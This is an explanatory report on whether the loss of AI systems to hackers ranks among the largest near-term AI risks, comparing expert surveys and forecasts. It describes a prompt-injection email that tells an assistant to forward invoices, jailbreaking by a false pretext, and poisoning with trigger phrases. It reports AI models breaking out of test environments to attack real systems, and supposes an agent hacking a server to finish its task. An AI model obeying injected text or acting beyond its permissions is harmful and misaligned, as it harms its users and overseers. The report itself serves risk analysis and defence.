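# Is the loss of AI systems to hackers among the largest near-term risks? Expert views and the arguments behind them

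## What it means to lose an AI system to hackers

AI security is the part of computer security that deals with attacks on AI systems and attacks carried out with their help. The field has grown along with the systems, which companies use to read mail, write software and help guard networks. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Some specialists place the loss of AI systems to hackers among the gravest dangers of the next few years. Others accept the danger but rank it below biological weapons, AI systems that escape human control, or the concentration of power in a few hands.

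This disagreement is partly about definitions. "Losing an AI system to hackers" can refer to at least three events, and "largest" has at least four meanings, so two people can agree on the facts and still give opposite answers.

### Weights, deployed models and agents

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples until the model produces useful output. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The developer ends up with a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

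A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, usually stays on servers that its developer controls. Customers send it text and receive text back through a website or programming interface, without access to the weights. Deploying a model means making it available in this way, and normally involves wrapping it in other software. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Both the model and the software around it contain safeguards. Filters that run alongside the model on the developer's machines block dangerous requests. The model's own tendency to refuse such requests comes from training and is stored in the weights.

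An AI agent is a model that acts over many steps using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. People can give an agent a goal in ordinary language and leave it to work with little supervision.

An attacker gains something different from each of these, and stolen weights offer the most lasting benefit. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's readiness for AI-related threats, quotes Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, who judge that in some cases, though not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. The stolen file doesn't include the developer's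 filters, further training can undo the model's refusals, and the developer can't cut off access by closing an account or recalling the copy.

An attacker who controls a deployed model can influence what other people receive from it, or see information that passes through it, until the operator notices and fixes the fault. If the model is an agent, the attacker gets its permissions, so a mediocre model that can approve payments may be worth more to a thief than a far more capable one that can only chat.

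### Three claims and a boundary case

The first claim is about model theft, which means copying a model's weights without permission. The claim is that within the next few years, hostile people will copy the weights of a frontier model, and that serious harm will follow that would not have happened without the copy. This excludes distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, even where the rival's terms of service forbid it, because a developer that distils a rival's model acquires part of its ability but never holds its weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) draws a similar distinction between stealing weights and trying to replicate a model by sending it queries.

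The second claim is that hackers hijack or poison AI systems that other people rely on, and use them to do large-scale harm. Hijacking means making someone else's AI system serve the attacker. The most discussed form is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in the training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants, perhaps only when a particular phrase appears. Bengio and colleagues say that secret interference with a model's development may become an important danger, but note that nobody has yet established how feasible it is in practice. They consider all such attacks most serious where the AI system does sensitive work. If an organisation uses AI to defend its network, whoever compromises that AI may gain access to the whole network.

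The third claim is about AI-enabled attacks, in which people use AI to attack any computer system, such as a hospital's records, a bank's servers, or a power company's controls. These attacks can happen without any AI developer losing anything. The claim is true if attackers do substantially more harm with AI than they would have done without it.

One of these three kinds of event can lead to another. A gang might use an AI model to break into a developer's network, steal a better model, and attack a bank with it. Anyone who estimates the harm from each kind separately and adds up the results will count the bank's losses more than once.

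One further case fits none of the claims. An agent that a company has given a legitimate task might break into another firm's server, without any hostile human directing it, because the server holds something that would help it finish. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database maintained by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, classifies each risk partly by whether a human or an AI system causes it, and by whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. Under that scheme, the break-in has an AI cause and is probably intentional. It becomes loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot readily stop, only if the agent proves difficult to switch off. The server's owner suffers the same damage either way. The case is indirect evidence about hackers, because it shows a good deal about what such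 an agent could do for criminals but not whether they could obtain one.

### Four examples

An engineer at an AI company who copies a model's weights to a private server and sells them to a competitor has committed model theft, which is complete as soon as the copy exists. It is still theft when an insider does it, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* points out that protecting weights requires defences against insiders as well as outsiders. The amount of harm depends on how the weights are then used. If the competitor only studies them, the loss is commercial.

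Attackers can hijack an AI system through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in text the system reads. Suppose a firm connects an AI assistant to its mailbox, and an attacker sends an email instructing any AI assistant to forward the month's invoices to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the attacker gets the invoices without needing a password. The attacker doesn't get the model's weights and can only obtain what the assistant is allowed to send.

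A criminal who pays for a chatbot subscription and uses it to write malware (harmful software) is carrying out an AI-enabled attack. The case is harder to classify if the chatbot refuses at first and the criminal gets past the refusal with a false story about a security course. Slattery and colleagues classify this trick, known as jailbreaking, as an attack on AI systems. For tracing harm, it belongs with AI-enabled attacks, because nobody else's use of the chatbot has changed and the people harmed are those who receive the malware.

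None of the three claims covers someone who downloads and runs an open-weight model, because the developer has published the weights and permits this. If a criminal downloads the same model, trains away its refusals and writes malware with it, the result is an AI-enabled attack that involves no model theft. Published models also set the baseline for the first claim. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the danger that a model's release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. By the same reasoning, someone who steals a model gains only the capabilities that the best free model lacks.

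### What "largest" can mean

A risk can be the largest because it is the most likely to happen, because it has the greatest expected harm, because its worst outcome is the worst, or because extra effort spent on it would do the most good. Expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its size, added up over all outcomes:

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

An example without AI shows how the four differ. Over five years, an imaginary town could have a burst water main, a river flood or a dam failure. To keep the arithmetic simple, each event has only one possible loss, and the council has $100,000 to spend on one of them.

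| Risk | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Chance after spending $100,000 | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst main | 90% | $1 million | $0.9 million | 30% | $0.6 million |
| River flood | 20% | $50 million | $10 million | 19% | $0.5 million |
| Dam failure | 1% | $500 million | $5 million | 0.6% | $2 million |

The three risks rank differently on each measure. From highest to lowest, the order is water main, flood, dam by likelihood; flood, dam, water main by expected loss; dam, flood, water main by worst outcome; and dam, water main, flood by how much good the next $100,000 would do. The flood ranks last on that final measure, despite having the greatest expected loss, because flood walls are expensive and $100,000 barely lowers the chance of a flood.

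*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 as advising organisations to rank risks by expected harm, meaning impact weighted by likelihood, and then to divide their effort in proportion to it. Under that rule, the invented town would spend about 63 per cent of its budget on the flood. Expected harm is a reasonable guide to which risks deserve study, but deciding where to spend also requires an estimate of what the spending would change. For AI risks, such estimates are scarcer than estimates of danger.

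Real risks are more complicated because not all of their losses are financial. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 272 participants, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The study rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, lists ten areas of harm that the scale covers, from physical injury and financial loss to privacy and democratic norms. The top level begins, for example, at more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Saeri and colleagues concede that these thresholds may not be equivalent. This matters for hacking because a cyberattack could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone.

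An average on such a scale doesn't measure expected harm either. A risk certain to reach level 3 and a risk with an even chance of level 1 or level 5 both average 3, but only the second could be catastrophic. Rankings can also change with the question. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in the experts' list of top concerns but twentieth in their severity ratings.

"Near-term" here means within roughly five years. Saeri and colleagues asked about harm between late 2025 and late 2030, so a similar horizon allows other evidence to be compared with their figures. It also separates the question from debates about what AI might do later in the century.

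### How the MIT repository divides the subject

The experts in the Delphi study rated 24 risks whose names and descriptions came from the AI Risk Repository, so what their ratings show about hackers depends on how the repository divides risks. To build it, Slattery and colleagues drew 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications and sorted them into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The loss of AI systems to hackers falls mostly under two subdomains, which are in different domains.

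Subdomain 2.2, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", belongs to the domain of privacy and security. It covers weaknesses in AI systems, the software developers use to build them, and hardware, when those weaknesses lead to unauthorised access, data breaches or manipulation of the system. It includes poisoning, extracting information from models, and jailbreaking, as well as accidental flaws, such as those introduced when a programmer accepts insecure code from an AI coding tool. Model theft fits under unauthorised access, although the short description does not mention weights.

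Subdomain 4.2, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", belongs to the domain of malicious actors and misuse. It covers AI-written malware as well as autonomous, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high rating for 4.2 therefore doesn't show whether an expert was thinking only of engineered pathogens or of attacks on the power grid.

The theft of a model belongs in subdomain 2.2, while malware that the thief later writes with it belongs in 4.2. Experts who rate 2.2 have to decide for themselves whether to include the harm that comes after the theft, because the short description gives no guidance. An expert who counts only the theft will give a lower figure than one who also counts the later harm, even if both expect the same events.

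An AI agent that breaks into a server on its own initiative falls under another domain, AI system safety, failures and limitations. Subdomain 7.1 covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. Subdomain 7.2 covers dangerous capabilities, including skill at cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues place harm that requires a human to use AI as a weapon in 4.2, and harm that could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident in 7.2. They add that the two overlap in practice, so the experts' ratings of dangerous capabilities probably include some of their worry about hackers, and nobody can separate out that part.

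## How AI specialists and national security practitioners rank the risk

Most surveys of expert opinion on AI cover how dangerous AI is as a whole, so they are little help in judging the risk from hackers. Saeri and colleagues note this focus in earlier work, including *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 published researchers, and they designed their Delphi study to compare AI risks with one another. A second comparison, published in September 2026, drew mostly on people who work or have worked in US national security.

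Both groups ranked hostile actors' use of AI as a weapon at or near the top of their lists, and attacks on AI systems themselves lower. But neither group could choose hackers alone, so the headline figures mean little unless readers know what else the respondents were counting.

### How the Delphi study worked

The 272 experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. About 45 per cent worked at universities and 24 per cent at other research organisations, while only 5 per cent worked in government and 4 per cent at frontier AI companies. According to MIT, the participants included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers from financial firms. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues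 say it had no influence on the data or the analysis.

The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated only those of the 24 risks they said they knew about. To rate severity, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. For example, an expert who gave 10 points to negligible, 20 to minor, 30 to substantial, 25 to severe and 15 to catastrophic would be estimating a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3.15 on a scale of 1 to 5.

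Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new protections specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to deal with the risks. Between rounds, the researchers showed the experts charts of the answers and written comments. A total of 214 people completed all three rounds.

In a separate question, all panelists, whatever their expertise, saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that most concerned them as causes of harm between 2025 and 2030.

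### The figures for weapons and cyberattacks

The repository's closest category to AI-enabled attacks is subdomain 4.2, which Saeri and colleagues shorten to "weapons and cyberattacks". Under business as usual, the experts who rated it gave it a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5 and a 21.0 per cent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. Catastrophic harm is the scale's top level, for example more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table gives the five risks with the highest mean severity.

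| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
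| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing to deploy AI and releasing unsafe systems as a result. "Dangerous capabilities" is subdomain 7.2, which overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks.

The order within this group means very little, because only 0.05 points on a scale of 1 to 5 separate the top of the list from the bottom, and the intervals for catastrophic harm overlap heavily. Those intervals come from repeatedly resampling the experts' answers, so they show how much the average might shift with a different sample of similar experts, but not how wrong such experts might be.

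Weapons and cyberattacks has a better claim to first place on the question about top concerns, where 26.8 per cent of the panel included it in their three and almost three-quarters did not. Power centralisation followed at 23.5 per cent, then large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence at 22.1 per cent. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each had 21.6 per cent. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent, less than half of what weapons and cyberattacks received.

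This result probably doesn't just reflect specialists choosing their own subject. Only 31 per cent of the panel claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, while 60 per cent claimed it in the difficulty of explaining AI decisions, which was not among the five leading concerns. Everyone also chose from the same list, whereas different groups of people rated the severity of different risks.

Experts estimated that mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by about 9 percentage points, one of the larger reductions in the study. That is a relative fall of about 43 per cent, compared with nearly 60 per cent for competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading these differences as estimates of where extra effort would do the most good, because a risk that starts high has more room to fall and some experts may have expected protections that were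 already on the way. The researchers also kept the description of mitigations deliberately short, so each expert may have imagined a different package, and they did not ask what the mitigations would cost.

### What the experts were counting

The 21.0 per cent covers biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as cyberattacks, so it can't be the chance of a cyber catastrophe alone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the category ranges from national autonomous-weapons programmes to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. They kept it broad because splitting it would have lengthened an already long survey.

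The researchers published a small selection of the experts' written comments on each risk, chosen partly because each comment reflected a pattern in what several experts had written. Of the five on weapons and cyberattacks, four discuss only cyberattacks, and the fifth mentions biological and chemical tools in a list. None describes a pandemic. This is weak evidence that hacking was prominent in the raters' minds and that their ratings of the category didn't reflect concern about biological weapons alone. It is weak because the researchers also chose comments for clarity and concreteness, and cyberattacks offer more concrete examples than engineered pathogens do.

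One of these experts argues that cyberattacks already do catastrophic damage. The expert uses a threshold of $20 billion a year, equivalent to $100 billion over five years, and claims that attacks involving AI already cost far more than that. This approach adds up the losses from many ordinary crimes and counts the full cost of any attack in which criminals used AI, even if the attack would have succeeded without it. Another expert might instead have estimated the likelihood of a single disaster, such as the collapse of several countries' power grids. The instructions asked about harm over five years and did not clearly rule out either reading.

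An average can hide this kind of split. If four out of five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and the fifth, who adds up all cybercrime, puts it at 85 per cent, the mean is 21 per cent, which none of them believes. These numbers are invented, but Saeri and colleagues do report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

The expert who adds up cybercrime losses is less pessimistic about recovery, and predicts a rough balance once attackers and defenders both have capable AI. Very large attacks would still succeed, but victims would detect them and rebuild more often. Losses could stay above the financial threshold year after year without any lasting collapse. The survey puts such losses at level 5, along with a million deaths, though the two are different kinds of catastrophe.

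Experts also raise worries about hackers under categories where the repository's definitions would not place them. One expert, commenting on "weapons and cyberattacks", argues that rising training costs make model theft more attractive, because if a model costs a trillion dollars to train, hacking the company costs far less. That argument fits better under "AI security vulnerabilities". Another names "weapons and cyberattacks" as a top concern because of phishing and cloned voices, although the repository has a separate category for fraud. A third raises prompt injection while discussing the loss of a shared reality, fearing that an assistant controlling someone's phone could act in that person's name. The researchers printed one comment, about criminals buying AI-enhanced attack tools as a service, under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "AI security vulnerabilities".

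These stray comments show that the boundary between attacking with AI and attacking AI was less clear to the experts than it is in the definitions. That doesn't make the ratings useless, but only a fairly large difference in ratings between the two categories means much.

### Attacks on AI systems themselves

AI security vulnerabilities, the repository's subdomain 2.2, had 103 self-declared experts, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks, but it is not among the five most severe risks or the five most common top concerns. Experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations, and only five risks stayed above 10 per cent, so the chance for this one must lie roughly between 5 and 10 per cent.

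The published comments suggest why this risk ranks lower. One expert expects AI systems to spread faster than anyone can secure them, as companies connect them to more tools, data stores and software components. This would cause frequent "substantial" incidents (losses of $1 million to $100 million on the financial scale) and some severe ones. The expert thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but plausible, either through the computers that run physical equipment or through sabotage of a component that many organisations use. Better security would make the worst outcomes rarer, but substantial incidents would stay common because more people would be using AI.

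A second comment gives a technical reason for expecting attacks to continue. A language model processes all its input in the same way, whether it comes from the system's administrator or a stranger, and has no built-in boundary between instructions it should follow and ones it should ignore. Defenders therefore have to add filters and other checks around the model, and those checks make mistakes. If this is right, developers can reduce prompt injection but shouldn't expect to eliminate it.

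These comments fit "largest" best when the word means most likely, because they describe harm that is close to certain but usually limited. A ranking by average severity will place such a risk below one that might kill a million people, even if the more likely risk causes most of the losses in a typical year.

Experts also disagreed about who is responsible for the risk and who is vulnerable to it. One objected to holding model developers mainly responsible, arguing that the weakness is in the whole deployed system and that whoever deploys it should secure it. Another disputed the panel's median judgement that ordinary users are highly vulnerable, saying that users suffer the consequences but attackers target developers and deployers. The panel rated finance as highly vulnerable to AI security vulnerabilities, and national security as extremely vulnerable to weapons and cyberattacks. It considered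 companies that supply computing power and data fairly safe from most AI risks, but less safe from these two.

### The harm scale and the choice of raters

The harm scale has no level for financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, a range that matters for hacking. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. Experts in pilot tests said this was too low, and estimates of current damage already exceeded it for some risks. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion. Experts who expected cyber losses in the tens of billions therefore had to round up or down, and rounding up increased the estimate for catastrophe.

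The scale also has a column for privacy, where a leak of identifiable data about more than 1 million people counts as severe (level 4), the same level as up to 1 million deaths. One expert mentions the 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross, which exposed data about more than 515,000 vulnerable people. That attack was substantial (level 3) on the privacy column, and one about twice the size would have reached level 4. A mean severity of 3.49 could therefore mean that experts expect many large data leaks, as well as that they fear mass casualties. This ambiguity affects the average severity more than the chance of catastrophe, because the top level for privacy requires a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy.

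The researchers invited 826 people, either directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other respondents came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. They also note that subject specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, although the forecasters' estimates for AI use different definitions of catastrophe.

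If everyone on the panel were too worried to the same degree, all the percentages would be too high but the ranking could still be right. A bigger problem for the ranking is that experts rated only their own subjects, so each risk had its own self-selected group of raters. With mitigations, for example, experts gave environmental harm a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the same as weapons and cyberattacks, but only 34 people on the panel claimed expertise in it. Readers who doubt that figure have reason to be equally careful with the 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks.

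The number of high estimates is another reason for caution. Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If those 18 were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, at least one catastrophe would happen about 85 per cent of the time. Saeri and colleagues say that nobody should read the results this way, since catastrophes are probably correlated and the experts never estimated the combined chance. For the same reasons, the individual percentages are hard to use as forecasts. They are better evidence that the panel ranked weapons and cyberattacks among the top risks than that the chance of disaster is close to one in five.

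Unlike most of the other risks in the study, cyberattacks have a long record. An expert can start from known losses and ask how AI would change them, which is not possible for an AI system that seizes power. But the record only helps in estimating financial losses, and only for the part of the category that concerns hacking.

### What national security practitioners said

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The Future of Life Institute supported and partnered in the project. This non-profit has called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The researchers sent 350 invitations through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and collected answers from April 30 to July 15, 2026. Each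 person who finished could receive $150.

Of the respondents, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Only 16 per cent named cybersecurity as an area of expertise and 15 per cent named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, while 55 per cent named technology or technology policy.

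Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked them to rank the top three threats from AI to US national security. The leading answers, with the share of respondents who put each one anywhere in their top three, were:

- adversarial misuse, with AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons as the examples: 72 per cent
- automated disinformation and narrative manipulation: 51 per cent
- cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems: 39 per cent
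- humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems: 39 per cent

Each figure is the share of respondents who named that threat among their choices, not its share of first-place votes. If every respondent named three threats, these four answers made up about two-thirds of all choices, so the other threats listed had limited support.

The 72 per cent is a large lead, but it is for a broader category than hacking. "Adversarial misuse" combines biological and cyber weapons, as the Delphi category does, and the word "adversarial" can lead people in national security to think of rival states. Some respondents worried that an adversary's AI could erode American technological superiority. A foreign army that builds better AI of its own threatens the United States without any AI system being lost to hackers. Among those who answered the optional questions on chemical and biological weapons, the gravest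 concern was biology that could cause a pandemic, so that fear must account for some unknown part of the 72 per cent.

The option closest to the title question is "cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems". About half as many of the national security practitioners chose it as chose adversarial misuse, and exactly as many chose it as chose the gradual surrender of human decisions to machines. This places attacks on AI systems fairly high among their concerns, but not at the top.

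Asked what the national security community most misunderstands about AI, however, several respondents wrote that poor cybersecurity multiplies other risks. They thought it could let adversaries manipulate AI systems, make a loss of control more likely, and allow the theft of model weights and weapon designs. This is the most direct reference to stolen weights in the survey's published findings, though Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say how many people made the point. It also shows a weakness in ranking threats from a list. If a stolen model helps someone build a biological weapon, a respondent will probably record the worry as adversarial misuse rather than theft.

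The same applies to the Delphi study, which puts a theft and the attack that follows it in different categories. The lower ranking of AI security vulnerabilities in both surveys is therefore good evidence that experts worry less about break-ins as harms in themselves, but poor evidence of how much danger better security would remove.

Some of the survey's other answers can't be compared directly with the Delphi percentages. Twenty-six per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. That threshold requires ten times as many deaths as the Delphi study's and can't be met by financial losses, and the period is about twenty years longer. The question also covers every way AI might cause the deaths. Respondents gave a median chance of 33 per cent that AI would operate outside human control within ten years,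 though the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. Yet only 39 per cent ranked the gradual loss of human agency among their top three threats. Some respondents may think loss of control quite likely but not one of the worst dangers to national security, or may regard it as different from ceding agency.

The survey was by invitation, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that its sample probably contains too many people who already regard AI as an important policy issue. All 111 respondents were based in the United States, and 16 of them answered in an interview, where they may have felt some pressure to sound reasonable. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour those near the top of a list. That bias is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 72 to 39 per cent, but it could easily affect a tie.

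The two surveys are also not fully independent. Tkeshelashvili is also a contributing author of the Delphi paper, and many of that paper's authors served on its panel. One shared name among hundreds hardly affects the numbers, but it suggests that the organisers recruited from neighbouring professional circles. Agreement between the two groups is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

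### When the experts answered

The Delphi panel gave its final answers in November 2025, so its estimates do not reflect what AI systems did in 2026. At least one expert tried to allow for progress. Citing measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete, this person predicted that by the end of the five-year period agents would be able to overcome any digital security challenge then solvable. Others may have judged the risk by the tools they knew in 2025. The survey does not show how common either approach was.

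The national security survey is more recent but still misses some important events. Some respondents answered before Anthropic, a US AI company, launched its model Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and others answered after. The incidents that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss most urgently, in which AI models broke out of test environments and attacked real systems, became public only after the last response arrived on July 15. OpenAI, another US AI company, published its account of one of these incidents on July 21.

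If either survey were repeated today, respondents might well be more concerned about what AI can do to computer systems, but it is less clear that they would rank hackers higher. No outside attacker directed those incidents, so respondents who took them seriously might move the loss of human control up their lists and leave adversarial misuse where it was.

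## How forecasters, insurers and executives rank the risk

The organisers of both surveys chose people for their knowledge of AI or national security, not for a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) put one set of questions to AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who do have such a record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's founding paper, defines superforecasters as people who either finished in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency or did very well on a public forecasting site. Most qualified through the tournament.

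Insurers must price the risk of hacking, and company executives must decide what to guard against next year. Executives are more likely than any other group to rank cyber incidents first, but they are usually thinking about losses to companies.

### A harm event by 2050

The institute ran this survey, the panel's ninth, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It asked respondents how likely AI was to drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among members of the public.

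The death toll in that threshold is much easier to reach than the damage figure. One airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, while very few disasters of any kind cost $100 billion. Much of the 62 per cent therefore probably comes from accidents that would be terrible but far too small to count as catastrophes in the Delphi study. This may also be why the superforecasters gave a higher figure than the experts. Skilled forecasters tend to give lower odds than specialists on extreme events, but an event that kills 50 people isn't extreme in that sense.

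Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, and from cyberattacks. Military systems that use AI came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate human use of AI as a weapon. Because the Delphi study put weapons and cyberattacks in one category, this ranking adds evidence that forecasters who worry about AI are thinking of hackers as well as biological weapons. However, the ranking applies only to the lower threshold. A cyberattack could kill 50 people by shutting down a hospital, but killing a million with one would be much harder, so the order might change if the institute asked about deaths on that scale.

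The institute's summary doesn't give a separate probability for cyberattacks, and it doesn't distinguish between criminals using AI as a tool for attacks and criminals hijacking someone else's AI system. None of the results it describes concerns stolen models.

### The chance by 2031

The institute reports that, if a major harm event occurs, both experts and superforecasters see even odds of it happening by 2035. It then says that both groups gave a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031. The wording doesn't settle whether the second figure also assumes that the event will happen at some point. If it does, the median answers imply this chance for the experts:

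0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or about 16 per cent

The same calculation gives about 18 per cent for the superforecasters. If the one-in-four figure doesn't assume the event happens, the chance by 2031 is 25 per cent.

The figure for 2035 makes the lower number more plausible. Even odds of the event happening by 2035, if it happens at all, imply a 31 per cent chance by that year. On the first reading, the experts' estimate rises from 16 per cent by 2031 to 31 per cent by 2035. On the second, it reaches 25 per cent by 2031 and gains only 6 points in the next four years, which would mean forecasters expected the danger to drop sharply just as AI systems became more capable.

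Even so, 16 per cent is an approximation, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products. For example, three forecasters might put the chance of an event by 2050 at 90, 62 and 30 per cent, and the chance that it would come by 2031, if it did happen by then, at 25, 10 and 60 per cent respectively. The medians are 62 and 25 per cent, and their product is again about 16 per cent. But multiplying each forecaster's own two figures gives 22.5, 6.2 and 18 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

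### Why the Delphi figure is higher

The table sets the Delphi panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks beside the institute's forecasts.

| Question | Least harm that counts | Causes | End of period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues: weapons and cyberattacks | For example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses | One category of AI risk | 2030 | 21.0% (mean) |
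| Forecasting Research Institute: major harm event | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | All AI causes | 2031 | About 16% (implied by medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute: global catastrophe | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | All AI causes | 2030 | 0.08% with slow AI progress, 1% with rapid (medians) |

The two panels disagree by more than the 5 points between the first two figures. The major harm event includes every AI cause, requires far fewer deaths and has an extra year in which to happen, so anyone who answers both questions consistently would normally give it a higher probability. For example, someone who sees a 10 per cent chance that terrorists will use AI to start a pandemic that kills 2 million people by 2030 should put the chance of a major harm event at 10 per cent or more, before adding any air crashes or power cuts.

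Some of the difference comes from the type of average. MIT reports the mean of the Delphi experts' probabilities, while the institute uses the median. A few very high answers can pull the mean well above the median.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome in the Delphi study as an event, but experts could also reach the financial threshold by adding up ordinary crimes, as at least one did. Victims of cyber-enabled crime reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that level would total about $105 billion, which passes the threshold. However, SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) notes that only $893 million of the 2025 losses had a reported link to AI, which would total less than $5 billion over five years. Experts who count ordinary cybercrime could therefore see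 the Delphi catastrophe as nearly certain or far off, depending largely on how much of that crime they attribute to AI.

The Delphi figure is also for a "business as usual" scenario, whereas the institute's forecasters could expect governments and companies to react. With mitigations, the Delphi figure fell to 12 per cent, which is below 16. Expectations about policy could therefore explain much of the gap, and so could the self-selection of the Delphi raters.

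A lower financial threshold might raise forecasts considerably. In early 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* was 75 per cent, based on 135 forecasters. The question covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It requires twice as many deaths as the institute's question and includes only malfunctions, but its financial threshold is one-hundredth as high. Either forecast is hard to interpret without its threshold, though the threshold may not explain the whole gap between 75 and 16 per cent, because the two groups of forecasters differ.

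The institute's forecasts give a rough upper limit on the risk from hackers. If the median answers imply a 16 per cent chance of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from all AI causes, the chance that hackers alone will do Delphi-scale harm in a single event by 2031 must be well below that. The limit doesn't apply to losses that build up across thousands of separate attacks.

### Catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity

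The odds fall much further for an AI catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years. The institute asked for these forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

The median expert gave this catastrophe a 0.08 per cent chance by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100 with slow progress, and 1, 5 and 10 per cent with rapid progress. Forecasters on both sides argued that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a danger would ever grow so large. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

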